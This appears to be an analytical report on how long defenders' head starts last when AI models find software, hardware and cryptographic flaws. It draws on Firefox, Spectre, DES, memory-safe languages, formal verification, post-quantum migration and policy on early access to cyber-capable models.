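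Epoch AI mentions a claim by the security company AISLE that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview. But recognising a known flaw is much easier than finding it in a large program, so the claim does not show that attackers with those models would have found them.

High overlap may still not be enough to keep an attacker out. Suppose an attacker's search would have found ten flaws in the original program, and defenders have already repaired each of them with probability r, independently of the others. The chance that the attacker finds at least one unrepaired flaw is:

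1 − r^10

| Chance that defenders have repaired each flaw (r) | Average number left | Chance that at least one is left |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 99.9% |
| 90% | 1 | 65% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 10% |

Attacking a browser is harder because it usually takes more than one flaw. Mozilla says an attacker normally has to take over the part of Firefox that displays web pages and then escape from its sandbox. If the attacker's search would have found ten flaws of each kind, and r is 90 percent, the chance that at least one flaw of each kind is still available is about 42 percent (0.65 × 0.65). If r is 99 percent, the chance is about 1 percent. Defenders can therefore make an attack on such a program unlikely without eliminating every flaw.

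The Firefox figures give a rough idea of r when attackers have a better model than the defenders had. Mozilla fixed about 130 security bugs in February and March. Even if Mythos Preview could have found all of them, they were at most a third of the flaws it could find (130 / (130 + 271) ≈ 0.32). An attacker with Mythos Preview before Mozilla's April repairs would almost certainly have found unrepaired flaws. The two models came out only two months apart, though some of the difference in flaws found was due to Mozilla's greater effort.

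### A single lead or a rolling one

A single head start can give lasting protection against the model that defenders used, if they search thoroughly and install the repairs. Firefox probably still had this protection when GLM-5.3 became available to download in late August. Mozilla had been searching with a similarly capable model for months, had repaired what it found, and could send updates to users automatically. An attacker with GLM-5.3 could still have found something that Mozilla had missed, but far fewer flaws would have remained than in March.

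Searching a program once gives much weaker protection against better models. The jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview suggests that, in a large program, a new model or a better way of using one can find hundreds of flaws that the last search missed. A small program like curl may end up with almost no flaws that current models can find. Even then, its maintainers would have to check new code as they add it.

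A rolling lead works better under these conditions because defenders can search again with each new model. Once Mozilla had built its system, switching to a new model was trivial. Mozilla plans to scan every change to Firefox as developers make it, which would catch many new flaws before they reach users. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, Mozilla has enough time to fix hundreds of flaws with each new model.

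Most open-source projects do not, and their backlog of unpatched flaws reported by Anthropic more than doubled between early September and November. Until these projects can patch faster, searching them again with a better model will mostly add to the backlog, and attackers with similar models will be able to find many of the same flaws.

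## What did Spectre show about flaws built into hardware?

The main chip makers learned about Spectre in June 2017, at least six months before the public did. They and the companies they worked with used the time to build defences, but within about three to six years researchers found ways around several of these defences and later ones. Mozilla can remove a flaw from Firefox by sending users a corrected program, but a processor flaw is part of the chip. On a machine already in use, software can usually only keep attackers from exploiting the flaw, which often slows the machine somewhat.

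Modern processors save time by predicting what a program will do next and doing that work early. When a prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces of the work remain. Spectre and Meltdown use those traces to read secrets, such as passwords, that an attacker's program should not be able to see. Meltdown applied to Intel chips, while Spectre was harder to use but affected Intel, AMD and Arm designs (Fortune, 2018).

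### Six months in private

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for security flaws, told Intel about the problem in June 2017. The team normally publishes after 90 days, but it agreed to wait until 9 January 2018, according to a letter from Intel (2018) to Congress. The news leaked, and Project Zero published on 3 January. The private period lasted between 187 and 216 days, depending on the day in June, compared with 140 days for the Mythos Preview head start.

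The secret probably could not have lasted much longer. The flaws had been in most computers for nearly 20 years, yet researchers at universities and other companies found them independently of Google, as SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Hit by Meltdown, Spectre Respond to Lawmakers* notes. The repairs also attracted attention. Developers wrote the Linux defence against Meltdown in public but gave a different reason for it. *The effect of Meltdown and Spectre in our communities* (Edge, 2018) reports that people became suspicious when Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux, accepted a change that slowed the system down. Developers had no other reason to give for the Spectre fixes, so they wrote them in private, and some did not work as intended.

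How ready each group was depended largely on when it found out:

| Group | When it learned | How ready it was |
|---|---|---|
| Intel, AMD and Arm | June 2017 | Had updates, some of them faulty |
| Google's cloud business | Later in 2017 | Had protected all its services by December |
| Linux kernel maintainers | Around late October | Had a Meltdown defence, but poor Spectre fixes |
| FreeBSD, a free operating system | Late December | Released a Meltdown fix around mid-February |
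| Smaller cloud companies | 3 January 2018 | Had to improvise |
| US government's emergency response team (US-CERT) | 3 January 2018 | Had no time to prepare advice |

Google's work is the best evidence that the early notice was useful. Its engineers began installing protections against Meltdown and one form of Spectre in September. For the other form, they thought for several months that they would have to switch off the vulnerable features, which slowed many programs considerably. Then an engineer, Paul Turner, devised Retpoline, which changes programs so that attackers cannot influence the processor's guesses. Treynor Sloss (2018), in *Protecting our Google Cloud customers from new vulnerabilities without impacting performance*, says it caused almost no loss of speed. The early notice therefore gave defenders time to invent a better remedy as well as install the first one they had.

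The companies could have used the time better. Google's own engineers were not among the first to know, because Project Zero expected Intel to tell them and the chip makers expected Project Zero to, according to SC Media (2018). The companies then worked separately for a few months before combining their efforts. When the news leaked, even people inside the group were unprepared. Black Hat's *Behind the Speculative Curtain* (2018), the summary of a talk by some of them, describes how their remaining week shrank to less than 24 hours.

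Smaller cloud companies had no advance notice, although their customers also shared machines with strangers. Data Center Dynamics reported that DigitalOcean, Linode and OVH were among those that worked together after the announcement. More than 25 such companies eventually shared information in a chat channel, according to Digital Journal. One small provider, Divio, put its customers' websites into read-only mode and still had not fully recovered three weeks later.

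FreeBSD's security officer, Tetlow (2018), wrote in *Response to Meltdown and Spectre* on 8 January that late notice had delayed FreeBSD's fixes. Tetlow hoped to finish writing the Meltdown patches that week, but Softpedia reports that they took about a month and a half to arrive. Late notice may not explain the whole delay, since DragonFlyBSD, a related system, had a fix much sooner, according to Phoronix's *OpenBSD Gets Mitigated For Meltdown CPU Vulnerability*. OpenBSD's leader, Theo de Raadt, called the process "selective disclosure" in an interview quoted in Slashdot's *OpenBSD's De Raadt Pans 'Incredibly Bad' Disclsoure of Intel CPU Bug*.

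None of the seven large companies that answered Congress had told US-CERT about Spectre before it became public. At a Senate hearing, the committee's chairman said only IBM had warned the US government, although Arm's representative said Arm had too. MeriTalk (2018) reports that some Chinese manufacturers, including Huawei, knew before publication. Intel argued that telling the operators of critical infrastructure would not have produced fixes sooner and would have made a leak more likely.

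### Faulty updates and slower machines

Several of the first updates did harm. Art Manion worked at CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the disclosure of flaws. His Senate testimony, *Written Testimony of Art Manion* (Manion, 2018), lists Intel processor updates that made machines unstable and Windows updates that stopped some AMD computers from starting. Later in January, Intel advised customers to stop installing the faulty versions. Microsoft's first Meltdown update for Windows 7 created a worse flaw than the one it fixed. Meltdown let an attacker read protected memory, but the update let any user take complete control of the computer.

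Estimates of the slowdown varied widely. Schneier (2018), in *Spectre and Meltdown Attacks against Microprocessors*, estimated that the Meltdown patch reduced a machine's performance by up to almost a third. Google said its customers had noticed nothing. Both could be right, because the Meltdown defence slows a program each time it hands control to the operating system, and some programs do this far more often than others. Google also had time to tune its defences. But Google relied on a lack of complaints, which is weak evidence, and it had a commercial reason to reassure customers.

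Because of these drawbacks, experts disagreed about who should install the updates. Intel told everyone to install them as soon as possible. Manion thought individual users might gain little, and that operators of industrial control systems should test the updates thoroughly first. Shared machines were most at risk, especially in the cloud, where an attacker can rent space on the same computer as a victim.

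### Meltdown and the Spectre family

The defence against Meltdown has lasted well. Operating systems now keep their own memory more strictly separate from that of ordinary programs, and newer Intel chips can signal to Linux that they do not need this protection. Related flaws, such as Foreshadow in 2018, needed further fixes, but chip makers could design out the original flaw.

Spectre has been much harder to eliminate because it exploits guessing itself, on which processors depend for much of their speed. Each defence restricts some of the ways in which an attacker can influence the guesses, and researchers keep finding others. *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak* (2025) and *Detecting speculative leaks with compositional semantics* (2026) cite new processor attacks from most of the years since. These are some of the main Spectre attacks:

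| Published | Attack | Processors | Did earlier defences hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Branch History Injection | Intel, Arm | No, including some built into chips |
| 2022 | Retbleed | Older Intel and AMD | No, it got round Retpoline |
| 2023 | Inception | AMD | No, AMD had to add a new one |
| 2024 | Attack on a barrier that separates programs' guesses | Recent Intel, older AMD | No |
| May 2025 | Branch Privilege Injection | Intel | No |
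| 2025 | Self-training attacks | Intel, from 9th-generation Core | No |
| September 2025 | VMSCAPE | AMD Zen 1–5, Intel Coffee Lake | No, but wider use of existing ones can stop it |
| August 2026 | TONTOU | Intel, AMD | Mostly not, though one held on one Intel generation |
| August 2026 | Spectre on RISC-V | SiFive P550, T-Head C910 and C920 | Software defences did not carry over directly |
| September 2026 | Branch Target Reuse | Intel, AMD, Arm | Not on Linux |

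Researchers at the Swiss university ETH Zurich found several of these. According to Rigby's *Intel, AMD CPUs on Linux Impacted by Newly Disclosed Spectre Bypass*, their 2024 attack worked on the newest Intel chips of the time. In May 2025 they got round Intel defences that had held for nearly six years, according to SecurityWeek. Red Hot Cyber reports that the self-training attacks affected Intel chips as new as Lunar Lake and Arrow Lake. Buying a new processor therefore did not protect against every Spectre attack.

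The VMSCAPE attack let one customer of a shared machine read memory belonging to the software that runs everyone's virtual computers. Semiconductor Engineering (2025) reports that a fix would usually slow machines only slightly, and Intel's *VMSCAPE* (2025) says existing defences can stop the attack on its chips. The earlier work was therefore still useful in this case, even though the protection had a gap.

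TONTOU exploits a brief gap between when a defence cleans up the processor's guesses and when the processor uses them. MIT News' *New type of attack can slip past the defenses* reports that two researchers tested four generations of Intel and AMD processors and caused wrong guesses on chips from both companies. Their full attack was on an AMD machine running Linux. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the machine had every default defence against this form of Spectre switched on, and that the attack copied the file of protected passwords in five of ten attempts. Intel considers its existing guidance sufficient (*TONTOU*, 2026). The experiments do not contradict this, since they did not include a complete attack on an Intel chip, but the researchers did defeat two Intel protections.

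A month later, the Amsterdam research group VUSec published a Spectre attack called Branch Target Reuse, which affects Intel, AMD and Arm chips (Kovacs, 2026, *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks*). The attack could reveal the hashed form of a Linux administrator's password within minutes (Underhill, 2026, *New Spectre Attack Leaks Linux Root Password Hash in Minutes*).

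The Retpoline defence held for about four and a half years, from January 2018 until Retbleed defeated it in July 2022. Safe-RET, which AMD introduced in August 2023, held for three years until TONTOU defeated it. These periods understate how long defences last in general, because they leave out defences that nobody has broken. But they may overstate how long the failed defences kept out secretive attackers, who could have found a way round them before researchers published one.

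Defenders also had a new head start each time researchers reported an attack privately. The MIT researchers told AMD and Intel about TONTOU on 5 February 2026, reached the Linux maintainers in March and published six months after the first notice. AMD warned cloud providers before publication and has since released a patch. Protection against Spectre has therefore depended on friendly researchers repeatedly finding the next attack and telling the chip makers first. *SpecIBT* (2026) notes that even Linux is still sometimes vulnerable to Spectre after years of expert work, and that projects with fewer resources seem to do worse.

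The work done on older processor designs did not automatically protect new ones. SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* (2026) reports that three commercial processors based on RISC-V, an open standard, were vulnerable to all the main forms of Spectre. Some people had thought that simpler designs would escape it. At the panel that Edge covered in January 2018, the hardware designer Andrew Huang had warned that open hardware would be just as vulnerable.

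### Replacing the hardware

Software can remedy some of these flaws, but Manion told the Senate that fully resolving most of them would require newly designed processors. Designing, making and selling a new chip takes years. In January 2018 US-CERT recommended replacing affected processors, which Schneier called "ridiculous security advice" because nearly every major processor was vulnerable to some form of the attacks. Intel promised design changes later that year, but they could help only people who bought the new chips.

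Ee and Kraprayoon note that affected hardware can stay in service for decades. Even a company that replaced a fifth of its servers every year would need five years to replace them all, assuming safe chips were on sale from the first day. In a 140-day head start, it would replace about 8 percent of them (0.2 × 140/365 ≈ 0.08). Defenders can therefore use a head start on hardware flaws mainly to prepare temporary protections.

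Those protections also take longer to distribute than an ordinary software update. In November 2026, researchers published two attacks, Mior and Skyfall, on a feature of AMD server chips that is meant to hide customers' data from the machine's owner. According to The Hacker News' *Side-Channel Attack* (2026), AMD's basic fixes dated from 12 August. But AMD planned to give server makers the complete updates for Skyfall in November and for Mior in December, with fixes for embedded chips to follow. Customers then had to get the updates from their server makers. The attacks were public before many customers could install a fix, although both require an attacker who already controls much of the server.

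### Has anyone used Spectre in a real attack?

There is little public evidence of real attacks. Intel told Congress in 2018 that it had seen no sign of any, and as of August 2026 it had not observed a complete real-world attack with TONTOU on its processors. Malware samples using the original flaws appeared within weeks of publication, but most seem to have been copies of researchers' test code. In 2026 researchers used Spectre to steal a secret they had planted on the live network of Cloudflare, which runs many customers' code side by side. Cloudflare said it had found no sign of such an attack by anyone else in the previous three years.

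The defences probably prevented some attacks, since the largest cloud companies, where an attacker would gain most, installed them first. But they cannot fully explain why there was no publicly known wave of attacks. Smaller cloud companies were unprepared in January 2018, and FreeBSD had no Meltdown fix for more than a month. If the defences had been the main obstacle, attackers should have turned to these easier targets.

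A better explanation is that an attacker usually has to run a program on the victim's machine or in the victim's browser to use Spectre, and someone who can do that often has easier ways to steal data. The attack is also slow. TONTOU read 5.47 bytes per second in the demonstration, so copying one gigabyte would take almost six years. An attacker can steal a password file much faster, but has to find it first. Schneier judged in 2018 that many internet-connected devices were already so insecure that Spectre hardly added to their risk.

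Some attacks may also have gone unseen. One expert quoted by MeriTalk said there had been no way to tell whether anyone had used the flaws during the 20 years before their discovery. At the January 2018 panel, the moderator mentioned rumours that someone had offered the flaws for sale before publication. Huang thought state spies had probably learned of them at the same time as the private group, by monitoring the group's communications. Neither claim has public proof. A spy agency with one valuable target in a shared data centre would have more reason than a criminal to use a slow attack that leaves few traces, so the lack of reports is stronger evidence that criminals didn't use the flaws than that spies didn't.

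The small number of known attacks therefore does not show that the private period prevented much harm. Kees Cook, a Google engineer on the panel, pointed out that if the news had broken in July 2017, there would have been no fix for months. This is a good reason to think the early work reduced exposure, though nobody can tell how many attackers would have taken advantage of the delay.

### AI and processor flaws

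Defenders in 2017 knew exactly which flaws to fix, unlike defenders who have a head start with an AI model. Spectre therefore offers little evidence on how long attackers need to obtain a comparable model, but it shows how much work a few hardware flaws can create. Hundreds of engineers at Google and other companies spent months on three variants. If AI found dozens of such flaws at once, the same companies could not give each one that much attention.

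Researchers have begun to use AI to look for hardware flaws, though automated searches for processor leaks existed before AI agents. *ProcReverser* (2026) describes a team of agents that works out a processor's hidden design from the outside to look for vulnerabilities. It cites two other AI projects from 2026, one for finding leaks and one for building demonstration attacks. *Mjolnir* (2026) applies agents to the design code of chips and to firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls a machine. As far as is publicly known, people, not AI, found the main Spectre variants, and AI has not yet found a processor flaw as widespread.

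Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) describes using an unreleased AI model to find a serious flaw in EDK II, an open-source project on which most server firmware depends. Anthropic helped to patch the flaw but warned that the fix could take months to reach machines in use.

Ee and Kraprayoon suggest that hardware could be the next priority for early access, after critical services and widely shared software, because preparing a workaround is much easier before attacks begin. AI could be even more useful before a chip goes on sale, because the chip's designers can use it to search the private design code, which outsiders normally lack, and correct a mistake before it is in millions of machines. In processors already in use, the same search would find more flaws that defenders can only work around.

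## Which protections have outlasted new methods of attack?

The most durable protections rule out a whole class of flaw or correct a design before anyone relies on it, whereas a patch removes only one flaw. Several of these protections have held for over a decade, sometimes against attack methods that became public only later. But they usually take years to put in place, far longer than the 140-day Mythos Preview head start, and attackers can still exploit anything these protections don't cover.

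### DES: a strong design with a short key

The Data Encryption Standard (DES) is a cipher, a method of scrambling messages with a secret key. A team at IBM developed it around 1974, and it became a US national standard in 1977, according to Coppersmith's *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*.

The team had a head start of about 16 years because it already knew about differential cryptanalysis, which became public only when Biham and Shamir (1990) described it in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*. In this attack, the attacker gets many pairs of chosen messages encrypted and works out the key from how the differences between them spread through the cipher.

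DES scrambles each block of text in 16 rounds. Biham and Shamir could break a version with eight rounds in a few minutes on a PC, and their attack was faster than trying every key on versions with up to 15. They later extended it to all 16, but Coppersmith calculated that an attacker would need to have more than 10^15 bytes of chosen text encrypted, which would take over 30 years at a megabyte per second.

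This resistance was deliberate. In a late note in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, Biham and Shamir report that Coppersmith, who had helped design DES, told them the team knew of the method in 1974. He said the team had designed the cipher's S-boxes, the tables that replace one group of bits with another, with the method in mind.

IBM kept differential cryptanalysis secret at the request of the US National Security Agency (NSA), according to the journalist Steven Levy, as cited in SolarSPELL's encyclopedia entry. The secrecy protected DES, but it meant that designers of other ciphers weren't warned about the technique. One of those ciphers, FEAL, prompted Biham and Shamir to develop the first version of their attack.

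DES failed because its key was too short. The NSA had wanted a 48-bit key and IBM a 64-bit one, and they compromised on 56 bits, according to the encyclopedia entry *Data Encryption Standard*. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found a DES key in 56 hours by trying one key after another on a machine that had cost less than $250,000. Each extra bit doubles the work, so a similar search would have taken 13 minutes for a 48-bit key and about 20 months for a 64-bit one.

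Schneier's *Differential and Linear Cryptanalysis* describes a second new attack from the 1990s, linear cryptanalysis, which, like the first, requires a large amount of text encrypted with the same key. Trying every key requires very little text, so it was more practical. DES therefore withstood a sophisticated attack for as long as people used it, but lasted only 21 years against a simple one that everyone had known from the start.

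### Memory-safe languages

C and C++ programmers have to make sure themselves that a program never reads or writes outside the memory set aside for its data. Memory-safe languages such as Java, Kotlin and Rust largely do this for them by rejecting faulty code or stopping the program before it does any damage.

Google now writes much of Android's new code in these languages. Android had 223 memory-safety vulnerabilities in 2019 and 85 in 2022, according to the security company ThreatDown, so the number was halving about every 2.2 years. Their share of all Android vulnerabilities fell from 76 percent to 24 percent over six years. Google (2025) reports that the share dropped below 20 percent for the first time in 2025, and gives 70 percent as the industry norm. Because the number of memory-safety vulnerabilities also fell up to 2022, the decline in their share over that period was not only due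 to other flaws becoming more common.

Google reduced memory safety vulnerabilities in Android without rewriting the operating system. Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) argues that using memory-safe languages for new code is enough to start an exponential decline in these vulnerabilities. Once developers stop adding memory flaws, each repair of an old one reduces the total. The argument fits evidence from fuzzing that recent changes introduce most bugs.

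The remaining C and C++ code is the main gap. A better tool could find old flaws there, as Mythos Preview did in other programs, and temporarily raise Android's count again, even if developers made no new mistakes.

Safe languages also have exceptions. Rust lets programmers mark sections of code as "unsafe", which turns off some of its checks. The Hacker News (2025) describes a flaw in such a section of CrabbyAVIF, an image decoder, that could have let attackers run their own code. The flaw never reached a public release, and Google found that Scudo, Android's memory allocator, made it impossible to exploit anyway. Vander Stoep (2025), of Google's Android team, reports that memory flaws are about 1,000 times rarer in Android's Rust code than in its C and C++ code, though the exact ratio is uncertain because there are so few Rust flaws to count. Safe languages don't prevent flaws unrelated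 to memory, such as a program showing one customer's records to another.

### Secure defaults: Windows XP Service Pack 2

Scudo protects Android users even if they have never heard of it, and Microsoft used the same principle in Service Pack 2 for Windows XP, released in August 2004. A year earlier, the Blaster worm had infected hundreds of thousands of Windows computers less than four weeks after Microsoft patched the flaw it used. Windows XP already had a firewall, but owners had to switch it on. Service Pack 2 switched it on by default and urged owners to accept automatic updates.

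A firewall that refuses uninvited connections can stop a worm like Blaster even if the worm uses a flaw nobody knew about when the firewall was built. The protection therefore outlasted the flaws of 2004, and later versions of Windows kept it. But Microsoft took engineers off the next version of Windows to do the work, and some programs failed until their owners changed the settings.

The firewall could not protect people who opened a malicious attachment. Office networks also usually let computers share files, so a worm that gets inside can still spread, as WannaCry did in 2017. Service Pack 2 made many other changes, so it is hard to say how many attacks the firewall itself prevented.

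Many newer devices still leave such protection to their owners, as the refrigeration attacks of 2026 showed.

### Formal verification

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property, such as never writing outside its own memory. A small program called a proof checker then confirms each step. A proof can cover every possible input, while testing covers only the inputs someone tried.

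Such proofs used to take an enormous amount of work. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating system core whose developers completed their main proof in 2009. The proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of code, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), a summary of an essay by the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann. At that rate, verifying a program of 200,000 lines would take about 460 person-years. The proofs for CompCert, a verified compiler, are eight times as long as the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025).

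Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that AI will make verification much cheaper. Language models often make things up, but that matters little because the proof checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. In some cases Claude first had to patch bugs it had found.

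Claude's proofs for 123 libraries cover narrower properties than the seL4 proof, which shows that seL4's code does everything its specification requires and nothing else. For one library for RISC-V chips, Claude proved that test programs built from the library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, provided they run as a single thread. That rules out an enormous number of possible attacks, since there are 256^100 different inputs of 100 bytes. The proof does not cover larger inputs, programs with multiple threads, or wrong answers that don't cause a crash.

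A better AI model cannot find a flaw that a valid proof has ruled out, so this protection doesn't wear out as attackers' tools improve. It can still fail in other ways:

- The specification may be wrong or leave out something important.
- The proof may assume that the processor works as documented. Spectre showed that processors can leak secrets even when a program is correct.
- Someone may change the code without updating the proof.

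The cost also limits which programs people can verify. In *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, astrangeattractor considers widely used programs of under 200,000 lines a lower-risk choice if there is a definite plan to get people to use the verified version. Larger programs need other protections as well. In *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This*, Galois, which sells verification, is more hopeful that AI will let verification replace the race to patch.

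### What the lasting protections share

| Protection | Time or work needed | How long it has lasted | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| DES's defence against differential cryptanalysis | Part of the original design | From 1977 until DES fell out of use | Trying every key |
| Memory-safe languages in Android | About six years to cut the share of memory flaws from 76 to 24 percent | Since about 2019 | Old code, "unsafe" sections and other kinds of flaw |
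| Firewall on by default in Windows | About a year after Blaster | Since 2004 | Attacks that users let in or that start inside the network |
| The seL4 proof | 20 person-years | Since 2009 | Faulty hardware and a wrong specification |

These protections worked without defenders having to find each flaw. Most also reached users automatically, which avoids the slow installation that weakens so many patches. But people remember successes better than failures, so this list overstates how often broad changes last.

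A defence against a whole class of attack can still fail if it leaves the underlying weakness in place. Retpoline, a broad defence against Spectre, left processors guessing which code to run next, and researchers got round it after four and a half years. Memory-safe languages prevent memory errors, except in code marked unsafe.

Changes like these are also easiest to make before many people depend on a design. The IBM team could choose different S-boxes in 1974 without replacing anyone's equipment, but lengthening the key after 1977 would have meant replacing the standard.

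A head start of a few months is too short to finish most of this work, though defenders can use it to begin. They may be able to finish proofs for small libraries in that time, now that AI can write them.

### Post-quantum cryptography: preparing before the attack exists

The move to post-quantum cryptography is a head start on a much longer timescale. Websites and apps use public-key cryptography to agree on secret keys and to sign software. It relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a reasonable time. A large enough quantum computer could solve the problems behind today's most common systems, but nobody is known to have built one, so defenders have had time to design replacements.

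The US standards agency NIST held its first conference on candidate designs in April 2018, according to its *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2017), a page it still updates. It published the first three finished standards in August 2024 (NIST, 2024). Researchers had more than six years between the two events to try to break the candidates.

NIST is still considering more designs, and AI now helps to test them. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that in July Mythos Preview took a few hours to recover keys that could forge signatures in HAWK-256, a version of the candidate HAWK. Another team used GPT-5.6 to attack HAWK in a different way. No deployed system used HAWK, so nobody had to install a patch.

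### Why late adopters cannot catch up

Attackers can record encrypted data today and decrypt it when they have the means. *G7 sounds alarm on quantum cyber threats* (Woollacott, 2026) calls this a leading concern for security agencies. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the NSA says adversaries are already collecting data for this purpose.

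Delaying a change of encryption does more harm than delaying an ordinary patch. A late patch still blocks new attacks on that flaw, but a late change of encryption protects only what the company sends from then on, because it cannot re-encrypt the copies that attackers already hold.

Suppose data must stay secret for s years, its owner will switch in m years, and attackers will be able to decrypt the old system in a years. Some data will be exposed while it is still sensitive if:

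s + m > a

Suppose medical records must stay secret for ten years, a hospital will switch to new encryption in four years, and attackers will be able to break the old encryption in nine. Records sent today will be exposed for the last year they need to stay secret. Those sent just before the switch must stay secret until year 14, so they will be exposed for five years. Switching after one year would protect three more years of records, but nothing could protect those that attackers had already copied.

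Signatures are different, because an attacker can't forge one until the means to do so exist. An organisation that replaces its signatures just before then can still be in time. This may be why a US executive order in June set an earlier deadline for encryption keys than for signatures.

### The lattice results of November 2026

Two of NIST's main standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Both use structured lattices, whose extra pattern makes the standards more efficient but may also give an attacker something to exploit.

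On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers by an internal version of Claude, two weeks after sharing the results with outside cryptographers. One paper describes a new quantum attack on structured lattices, and the other three support the security of lattice cryptography (Martin, 2026, *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*).

A panel of cryptographers reviewed them in the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). For a lattice made of k components of size n, the number of steps in the attack grows roughly as:

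n^(p(k) × log n)

Here p(k) is a polynomial in k. For a fixed k, this grows much more slowly with n than cryptographers had expected for any attack. But ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and become more secure by adding components, so the improvement does not apply to them directly. Even against their smallest versions, the attack would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, which is vastly more than the best earlier attacks need.

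The panel expects researchers to improve the attack soon but doesn't know whether the improvements will ever threaten the standards. This is hard to tell because nobody knows how far the other factors in the exponent can shrink. Those factors account for most of the computation the attack needs, since n^(log n) is only 2^64 when n is 256 and the logarithm is base 2.

The panel still recommends continuing the switch, because a quantum computer could break the old systems with far fewer resources. NIST (2026) also remains confident in its post-quantum standards. The panel advises organisations to use the highest security level they can, combine systems based on different mathematics, and make each one easy to replace. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) also argues for being able to change algorithms quickly. In effect, both treat even the new standards as protection that may need replacing.

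### The unpublished discoveries

A separate set of discoveries concerns cryptography that people already use. The NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office announced on 2 December that AI companies had privately disclosed these discoveries. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch, as Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds*.

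The next day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's NCSC, confirmed that this discovery was new, valid and unrelated to the lattice papers (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it.

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics underlying certain algorithms and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Neither the companies nor the agencies have named the algorithms. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects several guesses, but no official has confirmed any of them.

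It is unclear how long this head start will last. Two companies found weaknesses independently, so a third could too, and Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew about them. If mathematical skill spreads as quickly as hacking skill has, open-weight models could reach the same level within four to seven months of the first closed models, but they might not find the same weaknesses. The companies are therefore keeping their methods secret and adding safeguards to stop their models from helping with such attacks.

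### How far the switch has got

About 70 percent of browser traffic reaching Cloudflare now uses ML-KEM, usually together with an older algorithm so that an attacker has to break both. Whitehouse gives a similar figure for UK internet traffic. Automatic updates deliver ML-KEM to browsers and phones.

These figures make the switch look more complete than it is. They measure traffic rather than the number of machines, and ML-KEM does not replace signatures. A browser's connection to Cloudflare is also separate from Cloudflare's connection to the website's own server, and that second connection may still use older encryption. GeekRadar's *Cloudflare has two post-quantum charts. Only one counts requests* (2026) warns that Cloudflare measures the two connections in different units, so the figures cannot be combined into a single adoption rate. Cloudflare's *Automatic Key Exchange* (2026) describes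 a system that handles 45 billion connections a day to customers' servers and uses post-quantum encryption wherever a server supports it.

| Who | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | First half of 2027, several years earlier than planned |
| Cloudflare | 2027, previously 2029 |
| Highest-priority UK systems | End of 2030 |
| Most important US government systems | 2030 for keys, 2031 for signatures |
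| All US federal agencies | 2035 |

Cloudflare (2026) moved its date because of AI-accelerated research. The British deadline has not changed, and Whitehouse stressed that it is not optional. NIST published its transition plan, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), in October. By early December, according to Soghoian, it was preparing a faster timetable for retiring the old algorithms.

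Soghoian expects a rushed switch to post-quantum protection to be far more expensive and disruptive than a planned one, and to take some important systems offline. The NSA warns that organisations that buy equipment without this protection may later have to replace the hardware.

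## Who should get early access, and does the choice affect how long protection lasts?

Who gets early access probably affects how many systems a head start protects more than how long the protection lasts. A company that can repair its own product and send out the fix protects all its customers, while a hospital given the same AI model may be unable to use it. But no developer or government has published evidence that its choice of recipients changed the number of systems protected.

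### A short list or thousands of defenders?

Anthropic began with about 50 organisations, many of which make software that much of the world depends on. One fix by Apple or Microsoft can protect every customer whose device installs it. Ee and Kraprayoon proposed a similar coalition of "keystone defenders" in 2025. Their examples were Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, all of which later joined Anthropic's programme.

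A short list also reduces the risk of misuse. If each recipient has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of abusing its access or losing control of it, the chance of at least one such case is about 5 percent with 50 recipients (1 − 0.999^50 ≈ 0.05) and about 95 percent with 3,000. This calculation exaggerates the difference, because a large company has many employees who could misuse the model.

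OpenAI chose to give access to a larger group. In February it launched a programme for vetted security workers, announced in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). By mid-April it was extending the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders*.

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the company's approach "controlled acceleration." Many defenders get access quickly, but those who want more powerful or less restricted models face stricter vetting and monitoring. OpenAI argues that limiting such models to a few partners misses the main problem, because criminals already have useful models and will not wait for better ones. It accepts that some users may abuse their access, and plans to cut their quotas, move them to a lower tier or close their accounts. In May, members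 of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) also asked the White House to expand controlled access for trusted defenders.

GPT-5.5, a comparable model, came out only 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. This exposed a weakness in Anthropic's approach, because limiting early access to a short list keeps a capability scarce only if every developer with a comparable model also restricts it.

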